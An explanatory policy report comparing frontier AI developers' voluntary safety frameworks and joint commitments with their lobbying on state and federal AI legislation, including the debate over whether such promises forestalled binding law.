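# AI developers' lobbying on binding rules compared with their voluntary safety commitments

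## What developers promised, and what makes a promise binding

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, most of them have published safety frameworks, in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add once a model has them. A safety framework is a voluntary commitment, so the company can change or drop it without a legal penalty. Over the same period, state legislators and members of Congress have proposed binding rules on much the same subjects. A binding rule is a legal duty that a regulator, prosecutor or court can enforce. The companies have lobbied against some of these proposals, reshaped or backed others, and asked Congress for a federal law that would override state laws.

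People disagree about how the companies' promises relate to their lobbying. Critics of the industry suspect that companies made voluntary promises to prevent or delay a law. A kinder reading is that companies used the promises to try out rules that legislators later copied into statute. Which reading is right depends largely on what the companies wrote.

### One framework, step by step

OpenAI's framework is the easiest to follow because the company spells out each stage. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. In all three, OpenAI looks only for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has a threshold called High and a further one called Critical.

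A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and the help must go beyond what that person could have got from the tools available in 2021.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Some tests follow five stages of a biological weapons attack, from the first idea to releasing the weapon, and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Others check whether the model can operate tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online. OpenAI sets a warning score in advance. If a model crosses it, the company may run slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming (attempts by experts to coax dangerous help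 out of the model). It bases its final judgment on all the evidence, not on the score alone.

If a model is rated High, OpenAI must protect it against theft to a stated standard and have safeguards against misuse working before outsiders get access. There is no fixed list of these safeguards, but for every plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI must be able to show at least one of three things: that users cannot get the model to help them cause the harm, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

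A Safety Advisory Group of senior OpenAI staff reads the test results and the report on safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. The same executive leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so any independence in this arrangement comes from the board.

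A clause also lets OpenAI lower its own safeguard requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The promise therefore depends partly on what competitors do. That is an argument for a law that binds them all, although a company could equally use it to argue for keeping its discretion.

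### The first frameworks

Anthropic published its safety framework first. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 would apply to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help. Anthropic committed to test for this every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computation that goes into training, adjusted for better methods). It would pause training or delay release if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A designated Responsible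 Scaling Officer would report to the board each quarter.

Anthropic treated rivals' behaviour differently than OpenAI later would. To avoid a race to the bottom, it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline when it measured how much danger a model added. It did reserve an exception of its own for emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies, said it was adopting its policy unilaterally, and wished that all frontier developers would do the same.

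OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. This version graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025.

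The companies clearly read one another's safety commitments. In 2025 OpenAI credited Meta for some of its own criteria for choosing which risks to track, and noted that its internal reports paralleled Anthropic's. Anthropic had earlier thanked ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. By early 2025 these documents had something like a common form, before any US statute required one.

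### Two sets of joint promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight commitments. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a client note from the law firm Jones Day, names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and describes the commitments as non-binding. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, 2023).

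The text itself, White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mixes fairly concrete undertakings with loose ones. The companies would:

- have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, including for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks
- share information on dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments
- guard unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
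- reward people who find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on each significant new model, with its safety tests and limitations
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

No commitment on the list required a company to hold back a model. The commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2.

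In that document, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. On paper, at least, the commitments were an interim step toward law. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) read them that way too. It expected binding requirements to take time, and saw the commitments as some accountability in the meantime and a possible framework for later government action.

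On 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the second set of commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, which the British and South Korean governments co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai from elsewhere. The other three were Meta, xAI and Inflection. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

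The Seoul commitments went further than the Washington ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, which helps to explain when Meta's appeared. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported. Each company would decide for itself what level of risk was too much. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

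### Where a promise differs from a law

Voluntary commitments and binding rules differ first in who writes them. A company drafts its own framework, and even a joint text such as the White House list can include only what every signatory will accept. A legislature can impose terms that the companies dislike. In practice the two overlap, since a law may require a company to have a plan but let the company decide much of what goes in it. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, took this approach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue them. The bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration wrote to oppose it.

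Under voluntary commitments, developers also have much of the control over who checks their compliance. OpenAI's framework calls for outside evaluators when the company thinks a model warrants deeper testing and when such evaluators are "available and feasible". The company also writes the public accounts of its own record, such as *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let officials test models before release. Computer Weekly, citing reporting by Politico, noted that by late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Officials would have had a remedy if a statute had backed their request.

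Voluntary commitments and binding rules differ most in what happens when a developer breaks them. OpenAI employees can report violations of the company's framework, and the company promises proportionate corrective action. The only other sanctions are bad press, unhappy customers and staff who leave. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would regulate developers of the largest models. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by one of the bill's two lead sponsors, a cabinet secretary could restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million each per day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

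Finally, the company can rewrite its promise. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews a proposed change and the leadership decides; the 2025 version removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. Anthropic's 2023 policy was somewhat harder to change. It required board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose directors. To amend a statute, a legislature has to vote in public, though companies can push for changes. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits against the original by xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase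 State AI* (2026).

Voluntary commitments can still create legal liability. US federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and state consumer-protection laws have similar prohibitions. A company that tells the public it follows its safety framework while ignoring it could face a case for deception or for misleading investors. These laws penalize false statements but not weak promises, so a developer that openly loosens its framework before acting on the looser version faces much less legal risk, and one that never publishes a framework faces even less.

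### How a developer lobbies

Much lobbying in the United States takes place in private meetings between company staff or hired lobbyists and legislators or officials. Federal law requires regular public reports on lobbying spending and the bills discussed, but lobbyists don't have to disclose which side they took. Letters to a bill's author or a governor are better evidence, because the company has to state its position. Testimony at legislative hearings is also better evidence, as are replies to public consultations, in which an agency invites comments before it acts.

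Companies also work through trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, lobbied against SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how CCIA opposed the bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it. The governor signed it instead. CCIA had also claimed, in a study it produced, that a federal override of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the adoption figures were CCIA's own assumptions.

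An association's letter is weaker evidence of any single member's position than a letter from that member, because members disagree and some join for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

The remaining channel is elections, where companies and their executives can give money to a super PAC. This type of political committee may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

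### What federal preemption means

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called federal preemption. Courts apply it case by case when a company cannot obey both laws, and Congress can go further by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject at all. It is disputed whether anyone but Congress can do this. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC holds that neither a president nor an agency can nullify a state law.

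A few words in a preemption clause can greatly change how much state law it displaces, as the FRONTIER Act shows. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would displace a new Utah law with a 15-day reporting deadline, however weak the federal equivalent. In November Trahan proposed floor preemption instead, which displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. Utah's deadline would then survive if it was more protective than the federal one, though Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would judge that.

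Preemption appeals to companies because it would give them a single set of rules. At a Washington panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, argued for a standard that firms could follow in all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, objected on the same panel to a three-year override of state laws because three years "is a lifetime in AI". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier House draft contained such a clause.

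Congress had not passed a federal AI preemption statute by the start of December 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was still reworking her bill, possibly without Obernolte, while Democrats prepared to take over both chambers in January.

The earliest promises came before SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that led to the first dispute between frontier developers and a state legislature over catastrophic risk. This timing is equally consistent with companies making promises to forestall legislation and with the promises serving as early drafts of it. The table lists the founding promises and the main bills and orders. It omits companies' later promises and revisions to their frameworks.

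| Date | Promises | Bills and orders |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make White House commitments | – |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy; eight more White House signatories | – |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | – |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework; Seoul commitments | SB 1047 before California's legislature |
| September 2024 | – | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
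| February 2025 | Meta's framework; more Seoul signatories | – |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second version | – |
| July 2025 | – | US Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | – | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | – | Executive Order 14365 targets state AI laws |
| March 2026 | – | White House proposes a "minimally burdensome" national standard |
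| June 2026 | – | House draft with three-year preemption |
| July 2026 | – | FRONTIER Act introduced |
| November–December 2026 | – | Trahan proposes floor preemption; no final text yet |

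## The charge that voluntary commitments held off binding law

Critics of the companies' voluntary commitments make two claims, often without distinguishing them. The weaker claim is that the commitments are not enough and governments should legislate as well. The stronger claim is that the commitments delayed, weakened or prevented legislation.

Almost everyone in the dispute, including people who designed the safety frameworks, accepts the weaker claim that voluntary commitments are insufficient. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of these frameworks, wrote in *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation. Arguing that commitments are insufficient therefore does little to settle the dispute, which is about whether they held off binding law. That stronger claim is much harder to establish.

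### Why promises might not be enough

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, made an early case for this charge soon after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy. Critics at the time used that term for safety frameworks in general, partly because the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had released a template under the same name. *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (Wasil, 2023) raised three problems with it.

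He first objected to letting the companies supervise themselves. Their executives had put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and society does not let technology executives supervise nuclear plants or laboratories full of dangerous viruses on their own terms. He also objected that the policies depended on tests nobody had yet built. Aviation and nuclear engineers have lengthy protocols for recognising an unsafe machine, but AI researchers did not even have a full list of the capabilities to look for.

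Wasil's last objection was that competition would put pressure on a company to carry on regardless of its policy. A company might need two years to work out how to control its newest system, but believe that a less careful rival was two months behind. He noted that ARC and Anthropic had both written exceptions for such a case, although Anthropic's covered only emergencies.

Wasil wanted one of three binding measures instead: a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a model, a US licensing agency that could forbid unsafe development, or an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. He praised ARC and Anthropic for trying to address the danger and did not object in principle to companies making promises. On legislation, he warned that the policies "should not be used as a justification to avoid governmental involvement". He said that companies were not advocating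 strong rules and that there was some evidence they were opposing them, but he did not show that a promise had stopped a law.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and 2018 respectively, hoping that the company's unusual structure, in which a non-profit board controlled a business, might become a model for others. They left after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and he returned within days. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This is first-hand testimony, though from two people on the losing side of a dispute at one company. It is evidence about whether voluntary commitments will last, but not much evidence about how legislators react to them.

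The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, drew on their essay in its newsletter days later, after companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The newsletter piece, *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, accepted that safety frameworks were useful as one layer of protection among several, but objected that companies could violate them without serious repercussions. It proposed legal duties for chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers, since governments can track computing hardware more easily than research.

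Some safety groups had made the adoption of frameworks a main political goal, and had largely achieved it at the Seoul summit. The Center for AI Safety thought that further effort there would bring diminishing returns, and that the movement should put most of its political energy elsewhere. This suggests that voluntary commitments could delay a law even if they never impress a legislator, because groups that spend their time winning and monitoring them have less time to draft bills.

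A reader commented under the newsletter that breaking a promise is harder than this account suggests, because the company looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and the teams and procedures it has built around a commitment are hard to dismantle. This is a fair correction to the claim that promises are worthless, but it does not address the worry that people might overvalue them.

### How promises might do harm

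Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, did make that further argument. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) compares the new policies with risk management in older dangerous industries. A nuclear regulator starts with a tolerable level of risk. American reactor designs, for example, must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers then estimate the actual risk and change the design until it falls below the limit.

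Anthropic and ARC had instead set their thresholds by what a model could do. One ARC example was a model that let most people with a life-sciences degree match a specialist at developing a biological weapon. Campos asked why the line should be at "most", and whether helping a tenth of them would be acceptable. Nobody could answer, because ARC had not said what chance of catastrophe it would tolerate. Anthropic likewise described some dangers in its policy as "unlikely" without saying whether this meant one in ten or one in a thousand.

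Campos argued that this vagueness can make a strict framework and a lax one look much alike to a legislator, because they differ in technical details that neither expresses as a number. Companies would push for the lax one, arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would hurt innovation or help foreign rivals. Legislators would probably accept it, because it seemed to offer safety without sacrificing progress. Campos thought that even the name "responsible scaling" misled them, because it implies that scaling will continue. He proposed calling the documents "voluntary safety commitments" and wanted each to open with a statement that governments should not adopt it as policy.

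So Campos feared a weak law more than no law. That makes the stronger claim harder to test, because a statute modelled on a company's framework could support either him or the companies' defenders, depending on whether legislators would otherwise have passed something stricter. His view was also a forecast, published in October 2023, when Anthropic was the only major developer with such a policy, so he had no record of effects on legislation to examine.

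Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe wanted governments to halt progress towards human-level AI. When responsible scaling policies were new, Leahy and Gabe argued that the policies were making a halt harder to win. They said that many people who worked on AI safety privately believed a saner world would stop, but publicly endorsed responsible scaling because it seemed achievable. As a result, they argued, politicians heard far more about the endorsement than about the belief, and concluded that most experts saw an acceptable way to continue and only a fringe wanted a halt.

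As evidence, the campaigners reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They added that ARC had described its template as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They said companies' supporters constantly used this framing against them in meetings. These recollections of private conversations are hard to check, but they describe a specific way that a voluntary commitment could weaken the case for a moratorium.

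Readers objected to a different part of the case, Leahy and Gabe's claim that hiding one's real preference in this way is lying. One reader answered that a person may want a minimum wage of $20 and honestly campaign for $15 because it could pass. Another asked whether most people at the companies and their funders wanted a halt at all. If they did not, their support for scaling policies was simply their opinion. A third reader, who held the two writers' views less strongly, tried to explain the distrust. He put Leahy in the same camp as ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, and pointed out that Amazon had just promised Anthropic $4 billion, which gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models had not yet reached the level that would trigger stricter safeguards.

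### What the stronger claim requires

None of these critics set out the forestalling argument in full. Put together from their writings, it has four premises:

1. Lawmakers and the public treat companies' promises as a partial solution to the problem.
2. That belief lowers the pressure for a law.
3. Developers knew that their promises had this effect, or benefited from it.
4. The promises protect people less than the law would have done.

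Support for the first premise would come from legislators, governors or officials citing the promises as a reason to wait. The British government came close in May 2024, when it answered a question about mandatory rules by saying that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves. But a government that had no plans for a law anyway might have given the same answer.

It is harder to show that the commitments reduced pressure for legislation, because that requires a comparison with a world in which the companies had promised nothing. Bills fail for many reasons, including cost, party politics and fear of losing an industry to another state. The best evidence would be a legislator who dropped or softened a bill and gave the commitments as the reason, or a campaign group that stopped campaigning once it had won a promise. Some evidence points the other way. The issue of the Center for AI Safety newsletter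 that discussed the Seoul commitments also directed readers to an explanation of SB 1047, which suggests that at least one group following the commitments closely was still interested in legislation.

The premise about developers contains two accusations, that a company benefited from reduced pressure and that it deliberately sought that benefit. A company can benefit without having sought to. To show that it acted deliberately, one needs internal documents, or letters in which the company tells a legislature that its existing commitments make a bill unnecessary. Such a letter shows that the company was willing to use its commitments as an argument against the bill, but it does not prove that the company made them for that purpose. Its safety staff may have written the framework in good faith, and its lobbyists may have found a use for it a year later.

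Even proof of bad intent would not show that the commitments held off binding law, because legislators might have ignored the argument. A framework written with good intentions could still persuade a busy committee that the problem was already being dealt with. Wasil's argument works even if Anthropic was sincere, whereas insincerity is central to Leahy and Gabe's.

The last premise depends heavily on which law one thinks was lost. Leahy and Gabe compared the promises with a halt, Wasil with licensing or a cap on computing power, and Campos with numerical limits on risk. A company's promise offers little protection compared with any of these, but none of them was close to passing in the United States in 2023. It is fairer to compare the promises with the bills legislators had before them, allowing for poor drafting and weak enforcement. The gap between promises and law is then smaller and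 may sometimes disappear, since a law that only made companies publish their frameworks would add little protection beyond enforcing what they had already written.

### Why campaigners might settle for less

Economists studied forestalling long before AI companies were accused of it. They usually call it preemption, which in this sense is unrelated to federal law overriding state law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) bases its theory on an analogy with a dominant company that may try to keep a rival out of its market. In the paper's model, the potential entrant is a group of consumers who could enter politics to campaign for regulation, though campaigning is expensive.

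In the usual models of market entry, an established firm deters a rival by making entry less attractive, for example by building enough spare capacity to threaten a price war. Maxwell and colleagues found that self-regulation deters campaigners in the opposite way, by improving their position in advance. The firm improves it by more than it otherwise would have, so the campaigners have less to gain from a law and the campaign may no longer be worth running.

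Suppose, for example, that a safety law would be worth 100 points to its advocates, that a campaign for it costs them the equivalent of 30 points, and that the campaign succeeds half the time. With no voluntary standard in place, they can expect a net gain of 20 points from campaigning (half of 100, minus 30), so they campaign.

Now the industry adopts a voluntary standard worth *v* points, which stays in place if the campaign fails. A successful campaign now adds only 100 − *v*, so the advocates will campaign only if

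0.5 × (100 − *v*) > 30.

At *v* = 40, the left side is exactly 30 and campaigning is no longer worthwhile. A standard worth two-fifths as much as the law has reduced the chance of the law passing from one half to zero.

Yet the advocates are better off, with 40 points instead of the 20 they could expect from campaigning with no standard in place. The industry may gain too. If it loses one point for each point of protection, its expected loss from the campaign was 50, and its loss is now a certain 40. Together the two sides gain 30 points, which equals the cost of the avoided campaign. A critic who proves that promises stopped a law therefore still has to prove that they did harm.

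The advocates can lose by accepting the standard if its value later falls. Suppose it drops to 10 points because companies loosen their promises or stop keeping them. The advocates then have 10 points, when they could have had an expected 20 by rejecting the standard.

They could in principle campaign again. With the standard at 10, a new campaign at the old cost and odds would be worthwhile, leaving them with an expected 25. But if the odds have dropped to one in four, because the industry has grown richer or the public has turned to other issues, the expected gain from a new campaign is 22.5 points, less than its cost of 30, so they are stuck with 10.

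The question of whether advocates would get a second chance also divided Campos and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who replied to him. Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but expected AI's growing economic importance to create repeated opportunities for legislation. Campos thought there might be too little time to correct a weak rule before the systems became dangerous.

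The advocates can also lose without any decay if they misjudge the standard from the start. If they believe it is worth 40 when it is really worth 10, they will not campaign when they should. In the model's terms, this is what Campos meant when he accused the companies of overselling.

The same formula shows that the industry can offer a weaker promise when its opponents are weaker. If a campaign costs 45 points instead of 30, a standard worth 10 is enough to stop it, and at a cost of 50 the industry does not need to offer anything. If the campaign costs 30 but has a three-in-four chance of success, the standard has to be worth 60. Maxwell and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on toxic chemicals. They treated rising membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and firms reduced their releases where membership rose. This supports the idea that companies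 restrain themselves under threat of a law, but it is weaker evidence on whether the restraint then prevented one.

Later economists have hesitated to call the bargain a good one. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled activists, companies and a regulator interacting over time, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, accepted that society may gain when voluntary action displaces law, because this avoids some of the expense of regulating. They added that government regulation might bring larger gains, and that the benefit disappears if the companies' efforts are only for show.

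The model treats the advocates as a single group that weighs benefits against drawbacks, and the industry as a single firm. Real legislators have their own ambitions and may introduce a bill whether or not anyone campaigns for it. The model shows that voluntary commitments can forestall binding law and when that would do harm, but only evidence about how people respond to promises can show whether it happens.

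### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

The best evidence of that kind comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether modest voluntary measures by companies reduce demand for stricter government rules. Writing for Stanford GSB (2019), the business school where he teaches, Malhotra said companies may be trying to signal that they are dealing with the problem themselves, so nobody needs to invest in onerous regulation. His example from finance was that stock exchanges may avoid a tax by having circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices fall sharply.

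The three researchers ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can create demand for regulation. They reached the activists with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation society, and the officials through a survey that became the pilot for a standing panel called CivicPulse. For each of six environmental issues, they measured how a voluntary programme by the companies concerned affected support for government regulation.

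An experiment can separate the effect of a promise from that of the political threat that produced it, because the researcher controls what people learn about the promise. This is much harder with the history of a real bill, because companies tend to make promises when a law is already likely. Promises and laws may then appear together even if the promises make laws less likely.

Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This is less surprising among voters, who may know little about an issue and be glad to hear that somebody is dealing with it. But the activists had joined a conservation cause and might have been expected to recognise a token gesture, and the officials deal with regulation as part of their work.

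Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when every company in the industry took part. Partial participation was less persuasive, presumably because people could see that a voluntary programme would not restrain the companies outside it. The researchers saw this as a limit on self-regulation as a political strategy, since one firm's refusal to join can make it less effective for the others.

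### How far the findings carry over to AI

*What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by the AI governance non-profit Fathom, applies the idea directly to AI. It warns that self-regulation can dampen political support for public rules, and notes that successful private regulators in other industries usually work under government supervision, as the body that polices American stockbrokers does. The warning is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and comparisons with other industries, not on a measurement of what AI companies' promises did.

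Participation in AI commitments resembles the experimental case with the strongest effects, since nearly all the leading Western developers signed the Seoul commitments. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members but has no statutory authority. Meta joined the forum only around the time of the Seoul summit, so the forum covered less of the industry in the first months after the White House announcement.

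Other differences make the effect harder to predict. People have some idea of what pollution does and can judge whether a voluntary programme would reduce it. Very few can tell whether a company's tests would detect a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Some people may defer to the company that wrote the tests. Others may trust it less, because the possible harm is much greater and they have no way to check.

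Most voters have probably never heard of a safety framework, so they are unlikely to have been reassured by one. If the commitments did reduce pressure for AI laws, they more likely did so by influencing legislators, their staff and the few groups that follow the subject. The experiment on officials is therefore the most relevant of the three, but officials answering a survey have nothing at stake in their answers. A state senator deciding on a bill hears from lobbyists on both sides, bargains with colleagues, and may have staked a reputation on passing it.

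The experiments recorded how people reacted when asked about a voluntary programme, whereas legislators have had years to see whether AI companies kept their promises. A broken promise could strengthen the case for a law more than the original promise weakened it.

Finally, the White House had presented its commitments as a stopgap until regulation, so they gave legislators who took that wording seriously no reason to ease off on binding law. A company that later cited them as grounds for opposing a bill would have had to explain why the stopgap should become permanent.

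## Two defences: commitments as drafts of law, and national rather than state rules

Defenders of the developers have two replies to the forestalling charge. They describe the promises as early drafts of law, in which a company shows that a safety procedure is workable and legislators then write it into statute. They explain the lobbying by saying that a developer can want binding rules and still oppose a state bill, because it thinks Congress should make the rules. The replies are independent, so one might fit a company well even if the other does not.

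### Why try a rule before enacting it

ARC Evals, the non-profit that first proposed responsible scaling policies, is now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes how its staff hoped events would unfold. Within months, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy. Outsiders would compare the policies and criticise their weak points, while the companies ran the tests and dealt with the practical problems. Eventually several companies would have policies that had held up in practice, and regulators could borrow the procedures and hire the people who had run them. METR did not expect regulators to copy the policies unchanged, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

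Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, described it more fully in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He reduced a safety framework to a conditional promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not ready.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep expertise. If the model gave that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent, the developer could release it only in a form that reliably kept even a determined user from getting such advice, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could not do this would have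 to do without the model. Campos had complained that Anthropic and ARC avoided numbers. Karnofsky's example includes one, but it is the amateur's chance of success, not the chance of catastrophe that society should tolerate.

It is hard to find out whether a model has reached that point. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would ask amateurs with basic equipment and the model to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Researchers could substitute a harmless organism that poses similar technical problems, but such studies are slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model, answering amateurs' questions over Slack, and turn the transcripts into automated tests. Or they could quiz the model on biology, reasoning that a model that fails an easy exam could not replace an expert adviser. Most tests in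 2024 were quizzes of this kind.

A legislature that wanted to require testing in 2023 would have had to choose among these methods with almost no experience of any of them. It could have left the choice to an agency, which can revise rules more easily than legislators can amend a statute, but the agency would have known just as little. This lack of experience is the best argument for starting with voluntary commitments, because a company can try a test and replace it if it turns out to be useless.

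Karnofsky also sketched a timetable. For one or two years from September 2024, more institutions would publish such commitments, and those that already had them would learn which procedures worked. Formal industry standards and outside audits would come next. Governments could base regulations on the proven commitments "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", or from about autumn 2026. Until then he thought it too early to prescribe particular commitments, though governments could give companies incentives to write their own. His *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, from December 2024, argued that releasing risk-management practices early and improving them repeatedly might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

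The drawback of this timetable is that the public would have to rely largely on promises for two years or more. Karnofsky accepted that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume the commitments would be good enough to contain them.

Conditional promises are also politically attractive because they can appeal to people who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous capabilities will appear. Those who think such capabilities are imminent can expect the safeguards soon, and those who doubt they will ever appear can expect companies to have to do little more than run some tests. In *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano gave further reasons to think that frameworks would make legislation easier. They show regulators what companies already do, which can justify requiring it of everyone, and they make it more respectable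 to say that safe development may need serious precautions. His impression was that people with more policy experience broadly agreed.

### The aviation precedent

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, compared AI with early aviation in February 2025, as companies published new frameworks for the Paris summit. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, he noted that early airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices and technical standards through industry associations, and that federal regulators later built on them. He saw AI following a similar path, in which one company writes a policy, companies and governments agree on joint commitments such as those from Seoul, and the workable practices become the industry norm. If too few companies follow the norm, or it proves inadequate, legislators make it compulsory and perhaps add to it.

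The aviation example shows that voluntary standards can become law, but not that they made the law arrive sooner or made it stricter than it would otherwise have been. Wildeford pointed out that aviation had decades for this process, and he doubted that there would be as much time with AI.

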